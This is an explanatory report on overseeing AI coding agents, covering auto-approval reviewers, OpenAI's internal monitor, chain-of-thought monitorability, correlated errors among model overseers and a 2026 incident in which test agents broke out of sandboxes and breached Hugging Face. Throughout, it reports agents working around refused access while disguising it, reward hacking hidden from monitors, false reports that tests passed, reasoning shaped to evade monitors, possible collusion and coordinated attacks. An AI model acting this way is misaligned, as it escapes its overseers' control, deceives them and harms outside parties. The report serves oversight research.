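Anthropic's reviewer is probably better than a distracted person. It blocked dangerous commands far more often than the paid testers did in the August study. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

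The difference between real auto mode and manual sessions is weaker evidence, because users chose which mode to use. Anthropic quotes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when he works on live systems. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for serious harm, even if people review those actions well.

There is much less evidence that the reviewer is better than a careful person. Anthropic itself wrote in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. In Yan's experiment, people who decided case by case did slightly better than automated review, but they judged only 18 actions, and few users could give hundreds of requests the same attention.

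Many users of manual approval were not checking every action. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. OpenAI found similar rules among its own staff. For these users, a reviewer that misses 17% of overeager actions could still be a large improvement. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules, so the reviewer checks commands that the user would never have seen.

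A better reviewer could still lead to more harm if people respond by giving agents more to do. Anthropic reports that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. In the August study, the testers let through about 86% of dangerous commands, and the reviewer 11%. If those rates held in real work, agents would have to attempt almost eight times as many harmful actions before auto mode let through more of them than the testers would. If the comparison were instead with a careful person who missed 20%, less than twice as many attempts would be enough.

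Neither company presents its reviewer as a guarantee. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead auto-review into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues do not expect this kind of system to ever provide certainty. They also warn that an agent hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless.

Some companies therefore don't let the reviewer decide on certain actions. Engineers at Nuro forbid the most dangerous commands, including those that delete whole folders. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages, because he doesn't want an agent to contact other people on his behalf.

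## What can a monitor learn from an agent's reasoning and record of actions?

Auto mode and auto-review judge an agent's requests one at a time, and many actions never reach them. A monitor reads the record of a whole run, including actions that needed no approval, and can assess how all the actions fit together. It usually does this after the run has ended, when it is too late to block anything.

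### What a whole run reveals

Some harm shows up only across several steps, as with the shop whose agent exposed its customer database through three reasonable requests. The record also lets a monitor compare the agent's final report with what it did. An agent may report that all tests passed when it never ran them, and a reviewer would not catch this, because writing a report needs no approval.

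Earlier steps can also show that a suspicious action is harmless. Deleting 200 files looks alarming by itself, but not if the agent created them ten minutes earlier as temporary copies.

Many monitors also receive the agent's chain of thought, the text it writes while working out what to do. If an agent changes a software test that keeps failing, it may have found that the test was wrong, or it may be changing the test just to make it pass. The edit could be identical in both cases, but the chain of thought may show why the agent made it.

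### OpenAI's monitor of its own coding agents

OpenAI's internal coding agents can reach some company systems, and sometimes the code of the safeguards that restrict them. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes the monitor that the company disclosed in March 2026. The monitor receives the full conversation, including the instructions, the agent's written reasoning, and every tool call and result. Within 30 minutes of a session ending, it checks for conduct that conflicts with the user's wishes or company rules, assigns a category and severity level, and alerts staff to suspicious cases.

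In five months the monitor read tens of millions of runs and covered more than 99.9% of internal coding traffic. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, which went to OpenAI's safety oversight and security incident teams. Many came from staff deliberately testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest alert level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misbehaviour such as coherent scheming, in which an agent deceives people to pursue a goal of its own.

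If "tens of millions" means 20 million, the monitor raised a moderate alert in about one run in 20,000, or roughly seven alerts a day, which a small team can investigate. A false alarm rate of just 0.1% would have produced more than 130 alerts a day. Because the monitor flags so few runs, it is important to know how much it misses.

Most of what OpenAI learned concerned agents that were too eager to finish a task and too willing to work around restrictions, especially when the wording of a request encouraged this. In one case, an agent that had been refused access tried several times to get around the restriction and make its attempts look innocent, before it settled on an approach that complied. No single step looked obviously wrong. OpenAI concluded that its own instructions had encouraged the behaviour and rewrote them. Similar incidents then became less frequent but did not stop.

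The lack of top-level alerts is harder to interpret. By the rule of three, no alerts in 20 million runs means fewer than about one run in seven million would trigger one. But this limits only how often the monitor detects scheming, and an agent that schemed well might not trigger an alert. Less than 0.1% of traffic is uncovered, but that could still be thousands of runs. These come mainly from custom or local setups, so they may not resemble the rest.

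A monitor also depends on a complete record. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research found gaps in the system in summer 2026. OpenAI says it has fixed them while expanding its monitoring.

### Did the monitor catch everything?

According to Tarre, OpenAI says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees reported through other channels, and also found incidents that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. Employee reports are useful because they provide a second, separate list of bad runs. The monitor's recall, the share of bad runs it catches, can then be estimated as:

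estimated recall = cases that both found ÷ cases that employees reported

If employees reported 40 cases and the monitor had flagged 36 of them, its estimated detection rate would be 90%. OpenAI's result gives an estimate of 100%. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of reports, which Tarre's article does not give. The monitor could plausibly miss up to 26% of such cases if there were ten reports, or up to about 3% if there were 100.

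Biologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. They mark the fish from one catch, release them, and see how many turn up in the next. The method goes wrong if some fish are easier to catch than others, and the same problem arises here if employees and the monitor both tend to notice the most conspicuous cases. Suppose agents misbehave in 1,000 runs, conspicuously in 200 and subtly in 800:

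| | Conspicuous | Subtle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Reported by employees | 40 | 8 | 48 |
| Flagged by the monitor | 190 | 200 | 390 |
| Found by both | 38 | 2 | 40 |

The estimated recall is 40 ÷ 48, or 83%, but the monitor really caught only 39%. The general relationship is:

estimated recall = true recall + covariance of the two chances of detection ÷ average chance that an employee reports a case

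The covariance is positive when employees are more likely to report the cases that the monitor is more likely to flag. If employees report only conspicuous cases and the monitor catches all of them, the estimate is 100% no matter how many subtle cases the monitor misses. The estimate can instead be too low if employees know things that the record doesn't show. For example, they may know that a deleted file mattered to a colleague. But there is no sign of this second error when the monitor flags every case that employees report.

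OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in open-ended work. People could read a random sample of the runs the monitor cleared, but misconduct may be too rare for this to be practical. If the monitor had missed 1,000 bad runs out of 20 million, people would have to read about 60,000 cleared runs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. At five minutes each, that would take 5,000 hours.

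Planted cases of misconduct are easier to obtain, and OpenAI's latest monitor scored perfectly in a separate test in which an agent tried to sabotage code changes. The company notes, however, that the task was in several respects easier than monitoring real work. Agents may also act differently when they suspect a test. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of how often six models wrote that they might be under evaluation. Depending on the model, they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real Codex runs examined. A monitor that does well on test records may therefore not recognize misconduct in ordinary ones.

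### How far can a monitor trust written reasoning?

Most agents so far cannot easily control what they write in their reasoning, which makes it more useful to a monitor. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports a study that gave models instructions about their reasoning, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". One model used a forbidden word, noticed its mistake, and then used the word four more times. GPT-5.4 Thinking complied in only 0.3% of cases when its reasoning ran to 10,000 characters. Most of the models tested complied less than 10% of the time, though they followed such instructions much more often in their final answers.

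This inability varies between developers and may not last. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, writes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its reasoning better than any other current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test did not exist yet. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, reports that Google's newer model can often keep its reasoning from alerting a monitor when it has a motive to, but does worse on hard tasks as a result. This drop in performance offers some protection, since an agent's most damaging actions would probably be difficult.

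Reasoning can also be incomplete without any attempt to hide something. In April 2025, Anthropic gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%, according to Exame. Zaman and Srivastava later objected that a hint can shape the steps of an argument without appearing in it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed Anthropic's criterion were faithful by other measures. This makes the omissions look less like deceit, but a monitor still would not have found the real reason for an action in the model's reasoning.

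A persuasive explanation can make a monitor less accurate. In a security simulation, the UK AI Security Institute had GPT-6.2 Astra check records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. Exame reports that the monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's published account of the test does not give the number of records or explain why the monitor did worse. The institute warns, however, that related models may share blind spots. In other experiments, reading the reasoning helped monitors find problems that the actions alone did not reveal.

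Anthropic keeps the agent's explanations away from auto mode's reviewer to guard against this effect. A developer with enough computing power could run a monitor twice, once on the actions alone and once with the reasoning included, and investigate if either run raised an alert. On the institute's records, this would have missed at most 19% of violations but raised more false alarms.

### What happened when Google trained on written reasoning

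A developer that sees misconduct in a model's reasoning will be tempted to penalise it during training. Google estimated the effect of training on written reasoning by analysing a small existing training run, not part of any released model, in which the reasoning had influenced the model's reward.

Cheng quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by hacking-related terms in the reasoning, fell by 61%. But signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

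If the number of hacks rose in line with those signs, there would have been 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The hacks the model mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80, while those it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46. A monitor that counted only the mentioned hacks would have recorded a 10% drop, even though the total rose by 26%.

In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. Training on the reasoning therefore probably caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run. One small run cannot show how strong this effect would be in a frontier model, but it shows that a model can learn to stop mentioning a shortcut while still using it.

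### OpenAI's accidental grading

OpenAI found that it, too, had accidentally let graders see written reasoning while training several released models. It discovered this with an automated system that scans training runs for the mistake. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that this affected 1.5% of training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear sign that it made the models harder to monitor.

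As evidence, OpenAI reported that seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on graders' scores, and that the models' monitorability score stayed fairly constant during the affected training. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released code and most of the tests behind this score in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. The score is the share of misbehaviour that a monitor catches multiplied by the share of harmless cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 95% scores 0.855, and one that flags everything scores zero.

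Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI and judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the disclosure would otherwise have raised. It still worries about rare statements. Suppose a model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and graders marked it down only in those cases. They would then have penalized 15 attempts per million across all of training. The model might learn to leave out such remarks while its monitorability score stayed the same, and the developer would lose a warning it badly needed. Redwood puts the chance that the training suppressed such remarks at perhaps 3%.

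Nobody outside OpenAI can easily narrow this down, because it depends partly on how much training the company did, which is a trade secret. Redwood adds that the published evidence would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively.

Such accidents have happened at more than one company. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of the reasoning to the reward system during training of Claude Mythos. The same error had affected two earlier models before anyone noticed.

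### Training on a signal or keeping it for oversight

Google's result is an example of a more general conflict. The number of alerts a monitor raises depends on two things:

alerts from real misconduct = number of bad runs × recall

If a monitor with 80% recall reads 125 runs in which an agent misbehaves, it raises 100 correct alerts. Suppose the developer then trains the model to avoid alerts, and the number of correct alerts falls to 40. The model may now misbehave in only 50 runs, or it may still misbehave in all 125 while the monitor's recall has dropped to 32%. Training rewards both changes equally, and the developer cannot tell from the alerts which one occurred. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, thezvi concludes that developers should never train on the signal they use to detect misbehaviour.

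A developer that follows that rule has to leave unused some of its best information about what the model is doing wrong. According to thezvi's account of the safety report, Google takes a middle course by using alerts to find and fix training tasks that invite cheating, while avoiding the use of alerts to score the model. OpenAI likewise changed its instructions after the monitor revealed their effect. These fixes remove the opportunity or encouragement to misbehave, so the model gains much less from learning to hide misbehavior.

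Even without training against the monitor, a developer that trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest alerts is also selecting for versions that the monitor cannot read, though far more weakly than training would. Penalising only the final answer may also make the reasoning harder to monitor. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model a task that it could complete only by cheating, then penalised it for mentioning the cheat in its visible output to see whether it would also stop mentioning it in its reasoning. In its review, Redwood notes that such spillover does occur, and that models trained on the outputs of earlier models may inherit reasoning that is hard to monitor. Redwood considers both effects plausibly more important than the small amount of accidental grading of reasoning at OpenAI.

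Ordinary rewards may have a similar effect. The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug* reports the view of Bronson Schoen, a researcher at Apollo Research, that as training rewards behaviour further from the values a model professes, the model produces more self-justifying reasoning and becomes better at misleading a monitor. Schoen therefore finds messy, jargon-filled reasoning more reassuring than a polished account. A developer that tidies the reasoning to make it pleasant to read could be discarding useful evidence.

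### Reading the record too late

OpenAI's monitor reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end. If an agent exposes customer data one hour into a ten-hour run, staff may not find out for nine and a half hours. They can still withdraw the agent's access, restore files, warn the people affected and correct the cause of the mistake, but they can't make the data secret again. OpenAI says faster monitoring would be more useful for security and might eventually allow checks before an agent acts.

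A monitor can read the record while the agent is still working, but this takes more computation than reading it once at the end. For a 1,000-step run, one reading at the end covers 1,000 steps, while rereading the whole record after every step adds up to about 500,000. Rereading it every 50 steps reduces the total to 10,500, but the agent can then do harm for up to 50 steps before the next check. Developers can save some of this work by reusing earlier computation, as auto mode does. Even so, a monitor is better suited to harm that builds up over many steps. An action such as a payment or a mass deletion needs a reviewer that can stop it before it happens.

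### The people in the record

The record of an agent's run also shows what employees asked for and how they worded it, and may include passwords, customers' details or a complaint about a manager that someone pasted in with an email. OpenAI's monitor reads all of this. The company argues that it limits the intrusion by showing people only the conversations that look problematic. Assuming 20 million runs, the moderate alerts would have exposed about one conversation in 20,000 to an investigator.

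That is much less intrusive than having managers browse the records, but the company still has to store them, and a thief or a curious colleague might read records that the investigators never open. Tarre notes that it is an open question whether organisations can keep such sensitive logs private and secure. A deployer can reduce the risk by removing passwords before storage, deleting old records, logging who opens each record, and telling employees what the monitor looks for. It can also forbid using the records to judge employees' performance, because that would give people a reason to move their work to unmonitored tools.

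Privacy also makes it harder to measure what the monitor misses. To check a random sample of cleared runs, reviewers have to read conversations in which, as far as anyone knows, nothing went wrong. A company could ask for volunteers, but employees who agree to have their conversations read may use agents more cautiously than those who refuse. It could instead show reviewers only the agent's actions, with names and messages removed, but they would sometimes lack the context to tell whether an action was wrong.

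## What makes an overseer independent of the agent it watches?

Developers usually measure an overseer's miss rate on planted or collected examples of harmful actions. The errors of the agent it watches may be harder to spot than these examples, especially if the overseer and the agent run on the same model, read the same documents or answer to the same manager.

### Why shared failures matter

Suppose an agent errs once in 1,000 actions and its overseer misses 10% of errors. One error then gets through in every 10,000 actions. If the overseer misses 60% of the errors that this particular agent makes, six get through. The general rule is:

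P(an error gets through) = P(agent errs) × P(overseer misses it | agent errs)

The vertical bar means "given that", so the last term is the overseer's miss rate on this agent's errors. A miss rate measured on other errors can replace it only if those errors are equally hard to catch.

The same overseer can do well in tests and badly at work if the mix of errors differs. Suppose it misses 95% of the errors it would have made itself, such as trusting an out-of-date document, and 5% of all others. If 6% of the errors in a test are of the first kind, it misses about 10% of the total. If 61% of the agent's errors at work are of that kind, it misses about 60%.

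The same reasoning applies to a second overseer, whose value depends on how many of the first one's misses it catches. In a million actions, an agent that errs once in 1,000 makes 1,000 errors:

| Overseers | Errors that get through |
|---|---|
| One that misses 10% | 100 |
| One that misses 60% of this agent's errors | 600 |
| Two that each miss 10%, with unrelated misses | 10 |
| Two that each miss 10%, where the second misses half of what the first misses | 50 |

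In Anthropic's August study of paid testers, the testers would have blocked about 16 of the 116 dangerous commands that the automatic reviewer allowed if their misses had been unrelated to the reviewer's. They blocked 6. Even overseers as different as a person and a program seem prone to missing some of the same commands.

### Five kinds of independence

An overseer is more independent when its task and incentives differ from the agent's. An agent that has to publish a software update by evening has an incentive to skip a failed safety check, because it can then finish sooner. A reviewer that only decides whether the agent may skip the check doesn't have that incentive. Separate instructions are enough to create this difference, even if both run on the same model. But if the model learned a habit of finishing jobs in training, separate instructions may not remove it.

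An overseer is more independent when it has different information from the agent. If three capable models all check a payment against the same forged invoice, they may all approve it. A weaker model that reads the company's own supplier records could notice that the account number is wrong. Sometimes an overseer does better with less information. Anthropic found that auto mode's reviewer caught fewer overeager actions when it was also given the agent's messages and tool results. A version that was given only the tool calls missed the fewest harmful actions, but it blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

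A company could have a model from one developer review an agent that runs on another developer's model. This helps only if the two models make different mistakes, which is less common than one might expect of models from different developers.

An independent overseer uses records that the agent cannot alter. A monitor that reads a log the agent can edit is relying on the agent's own account. To avoid this, the harness can write each step to storage that the agent has no permission to change. This is safer than relying on a reviewer to reject the agent's attempts to change the log.

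An independent overseer answers to a different chain of command than the agent does. Suppose a sales director's agent emails customers, and the employee who handles its alerts reports to that director, whose bonus depends on this quarter's sales. The employee has a reason to let doubtful messages pass. A compliance officer who can halt the agent without the director's consent lacks that incentive. An automated reviewer is also not independent of the director if the director can loosen its rules before a deadline, whatever model it runs on.

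### Counting sources instead of votes

Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, measured how much it helps to give monitors different information. He had four small models check simulated payments against three records: the supplier's invoice, the company's accounting record and the supplier's website. Each monitor was one model reading one record, so there were twelve in total. When false evidence reliably led monitors to approve a fraudulent payment, it misled only those that read the affected record.

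Zanolini therefore tested a rule that approves a payment only if monitors reading at least two different records agree to it. The rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4% for the best rule that only counted votes, and was just as safe. It was not enough in one test, where the only monitors that still approved a correct payment all read the same record. No rule for combining the twelve monitors could therefore have been both safe and usable under every attack he measured. Adding an ordinary program that compares the payment's details with the accounting record solved this problem, because persuasion cannot change such a program's answer.

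Accountants have long checked payments against records outside the requester's control, and Zanolini does not claim to have invented the idea. This check works for actions whose details a record can confirm, but it would not reveal that an employee had been tricked into requesting a payment the company should never make.

### Different models, similar mistakes

Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance, so a high rate of agreement says little about whether they fail together. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with the following measure:

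similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A score of zero means two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. The measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Goel and colleagues applied it to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes resembled each other.

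*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in a larger group of models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked randomly among the wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more, but accurate models made similar errors even after the researchers controlled for company.

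A panel of models therefore provides less evidence than its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. He then used a formula from survey statistics:

effective number of votes = *k* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*]

Here *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At the same correlation, 100 judges would be equivalent to only about 2.5. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

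Choosing judges from different developers barely helped. The average correlation was about 0.44 within a developer and 0.39 between developers, and the most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a somewhat better result for ten openly available models, which were worth about 3.5 independent judges. But it too finds that shared errors persist across developers and prompt styles.

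Kohli estimates that panels of people are about twice as independent as the models. This comparison favors people, because he also used their majority view as the correct answer. However, all nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, and fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. These shared errors matter most for oversight, because even a rule that lets any one overseer block an action fails when all the overseers miss the same problem.

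None of these experiments measured how often one model misses another's harmful tool calls. Models' errors may overlap more or less in real work than on questions with a few fixed answers. Still, the results give a company good reason to test an overseer on errors the company's agent has made before assuming that another brand of model will catch them.

### Do models go easy on their own kind?

A model might also notice a fault and judge it too kindly. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to mark written answers without an answer key, and found that the nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%). The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy, but they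 could not show that similarity caused it.

Judges' favouritism toward their own model family is usually modest. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared how judges from four families rated the same answers, so that a family that wrote better answers would not look biased. Each family's judge gave its own family between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support than the other judges did. Much of the difference was associated with how predictable the text was to the judge. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) also found that all four of its judges favoured their own families, GPT-5 much less than the others. But in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Qwen judge rated its own family slightly lower. For a model that reviews an agent's actions, a bias of a few points in rating prose is a smaller worry than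 a fault that neither the agent nor the reviewer can detect.

A stronger bias appears when a model reviews something it has just done. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models to rate the same actions either in the conversation where the model had taken them or in a new one. Models tended to rate their actions as safer and more correct in the original conversation. In one coding test, the chance that working code was rated above faulty code fell from 99% in a new conversation to 89% in the original. In another, a model was five times as likely to approve insecure code in the original conversation.

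The bias arose mainly when the action appeared as the model's own earlier turn in the conversation. Telling the model that it had written the code made little difference. A developer can therefore avoid most of the bias by starting a new conversation for the review. Auto mode and auto-review both make the decision in a separate call to a model. A developer that asks the agent "was that safe?" at the end of a run gets a much weaker check, and may not realise it, because the bias often disappears in tests that use another model's actions.

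### Should the strongest model watch copies of itself?

In March 2026, OpenAI's monitor of its internal coding agents ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, then the company's most powerful model. Critics argued that if that model began to scheme, a copy of it used as the monitor might detect what the agent was doing and deliberately not report it, which is called collusion. They also argued that companies monitor agents because they do not fully trust them, so it makes little sense to trust the same model to monitor them.

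Marcus Williams, who works on the monitor at OpenAI, agreed that the company needs to watch for and measure collusion. But he thought the monitor's strength mattered most for now, partly because the main fault OpenAI sees in its agents is an excessive focus on completing the task. A monitor has a different task, so it is less likely to share that fault. He added that several monitors, including older models, check each run.

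There is some evidence for his view. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better both at detecting risk and at working out what the user wanted. In Goel and colleagues' experiment, similarity swayed the smaller judges most. But they also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, so a stronger monitor may miss fewer errors overall, but a larger share of those it misses may be ones the agent misses too.

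An invented example shows how the two effects compare. Suppose a copy of the agent's model misses 5% of ordinary errors and every error that comes from a fault it shares with the agent. An older model misses 25% of errors of either kind. If either monitor can raise an alert, and their misses are otherwise unrelated, the miss rates are:

| Share of errors that come from shared faults | Strong copy | Older model | Both |
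|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 25% | 1% |
| 10% | 15% | 25% | 4% |
| 30% | 34% | 25% | 8% |

The strong copy is the better single monitor until shared faults cause about 21% of the errors. Using both monitors is better whatever that share is, though it costs more and produces more false alarms. A real pair would do worse than this, because their misses are probably correlated.

OpenAI's approach of combining strength with variety is therefore sensible, but its effectiveness depends on how different the extra models are. A small model trained on the outputs of a developer's newest model may inherit that model's faults. A rival developer's model would probably have less in common with the agent, but OpenAI would have to let it read confidential records.

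The leniency that Khullar and colleagues found has the same effect as collusion, but it appeared in models that were very unlikely to be scheming. A monitor's leniency toward its own model is therefore weak evidence of collusion, and ruling out collusion does not show that the monitor is impartial.

### An economic model of a supervised team

Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, asks how to motivate the supervising agent itself. His theoretical model, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, has a designer, a team of identical worker agents and a supervisor. The designer cannot see how much effort each worker makes, only a noisy measure of the team's output:

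measured output = total effort + noise

variance of the noise = *G*(*n*) × *σ*² ÷ *m*

*G*(*n*) grows faster than the number of workers, *n*, because large teams are harder to assess. *σ* is the initial measurement uncertainty, and *m* is the supervisor's monitoring effort. The designer pays both the workers and the supervisor a fixed amount plus a share of measured output. They all dislike effort and unpredictable pay. The supervisor monitors because better measurement makes its pay steadier.

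Ray's main result is that when measurement becomes harder, the designer should mainly shrink the team instead of changing the workers' rewards. If *G*(*n*) grows as a power of *n*, the best reward for workers does not change. For example, if the noise grows with the square of team size, doubling *σ* cuts the best team size to a quarter. The supervisor's total effort also falls to a quarter, so each remaining worker gets as much monitoring as before. Ray also finds that the best supervisors should oversee the best workers.

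The model's practical lesson, that a company should run fewer agents if it cannot reliably check their work, is plausible, but the model is much less informative about independence. Its supervisor earns more when the team's measured output rises, and a safety overseer should not have that kind of shared incentive. Ray's supervisor can be lazy, but it never falsifies a report or ignores a dangerous action, and he leaves out safety constraints. Today's language models don't receive wages, so the payments can at best represent rewards in training. Nobody has yet tested his predictions on real teams of agents.

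### Who watches the overseer?

If training cannot make an agent trustworthy, it is hard to see how it could make a supervising agent trustworthy. The supervising agent would seem to need its own overseer, which would need another, and so on.

One reply is that the overseer has a narrower job. An agent might do almost anything on a server, whereas an overseer only has to approve or refuse requests, which makes the overseer easier to test. A faulty overseer can let harm through or waste time, but it cannot delete a database if it has no tool for doing so. However, a narrow job does not guarantee honesty or good judgement.

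People can also sample the overseer's decisions. In OpenAI's example of 10,000 actions, the reviewer refused only seven requests, so a person could read every refusal. Checking the 713 approvals would take longer, but if someone read 300 of them at random and found no mistakes, the rule of three would put the share of wrong approvals below about 1%. A sample of that size is enough to detect that a reviewer has become careless, but not to rule out a rare disaster.

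Having a person review a sample of runs prevents little harm directly. A person who reads 5% of runs and notices half the errors in them will catch only 2.5% of all errors. The sample is useful mainly as a measurement, because it can show that the overseer needs better instructions or that the agent should have less access. The person has to read the original records, not just the overseer's explanation, or they may repeat the overseer's mistakes.

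The last reply is that people hold final authority. A company can replace the reviewer or shut down the agent. People also make mistakes, as the approval study showed, so the objection applies to them too. Organisations have never found a perfect overseer for their staff either. They divide authority so that an auditor can overrule a manager and a court can overrule the auditor.

The objection is therefore strong against anyone who promises certainty, but oversight can still be useful. Another overseer is worth having if it catches enough of the errors the others miss to justify its cost. If it would miss 95% of those errors, as the testers did, the company would probably do better to restrict what the agent can access.

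## Why do frontier AI companies need checks on their own agents?

Companies that build frontier models run them as agents before anyone outside has tested them. In some safety tests, they switch off safeguards to measure everything a model can do. They hold nearly all the evidence about how their agents behaved and decide how much of it to publish. In July 2026, agents inside OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

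### Six weeks of warnings

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI was measuring GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, and it intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox. In August, OpenAI published a technical report that gives this sequence of events:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
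| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of disallowed internet access | Training and testing continued |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of a shared internal service | Took the service offline, rebuilt it and closed the known weaknesses |
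| 7 July | | Resumed cybersecurity testing |
| 11–13 July | Agents breached Hugging Face | |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a breach | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
| 19 July | The security tool raised another alert | Began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Staff found evidence linking the agents to the breach | Told Hugging Face and blocked the test |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, they also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for the tool that had raised the alert.

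OpenAI is more cautious than that headline, conceding that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The staff who handled the 27 June alert, two weeks before the breach, already knew that agents were using an improvised message board. But in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know that the board existed or why it mattered.

A monitor prevents harm only if people respond to it properly:

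chance of stopping an incident = chance of an alert × chance that staff recognise the danger × chance that they act in time

Suppose a monitor flags 90% of incidents, staff recognise half of those as dangerous, and they always act in time. The company then stops 45% of incidents. Flagging 99% would raise this only to about 50%, but recognising 80% of the flagged incidents as dangerous would raise it to 72%. Judging by the dates, OpenAI had more to gain in June from better decisions about alerts than from more alerts.

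### What training had rewarded

When OpenAI reviewed the research model's training, it found that graders had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour. One agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It found a way to read the original, copied it and received a reward. Another had to save a social media post with a particular timestamp, but its tools couldn't set one. It gave itself extra permissions, changed the timestamp and was also rewarded.

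This kind of out-of-bounds probing became more common during one of the research model's training runs. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed about as frequent overall, but more serious ones, such as those sharing data with agents that should not have it, increased sharply.

The test itself also encouraged agents to look for a way around it. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of these are probably impossible. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

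(93% ÷ 198) ÷ (7% ÷ 700) ≈ 47

OpenAI also found that the longer it let agents work, the more likely they were to join the message board. It calls the incident an outlier in which impossible tasks, long runs and messages from other agents coincided. That exact combination may be rare, but broken tasks are not unusual. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that during a month-long freeze on changes in spring 2026, the company flagged more than 10% of its training environments for problems such as reward hacking or tasks that did not work.

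OpenAI's evidence shows that the behaviour was rewarded and that it increased, but not that the rewards caused the attack. Anthropic tested the link more directly by training a model on 80 flawed environments from the company's own training. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems, going further than it did before this training. Bad rewards are therefore a plausible cause, though the experiment used a different company's model and simulated attacks.

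### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, often after recognising that it was outside their task. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

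The agents divided up the work. One coordinated the others and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others ran experiments that risked their own chances at the test but would give the group information. A monitor that reads one run at a time would see only part of such a project. An overseer has to compare runs to notice that hundreds of agents are working towards the same end.

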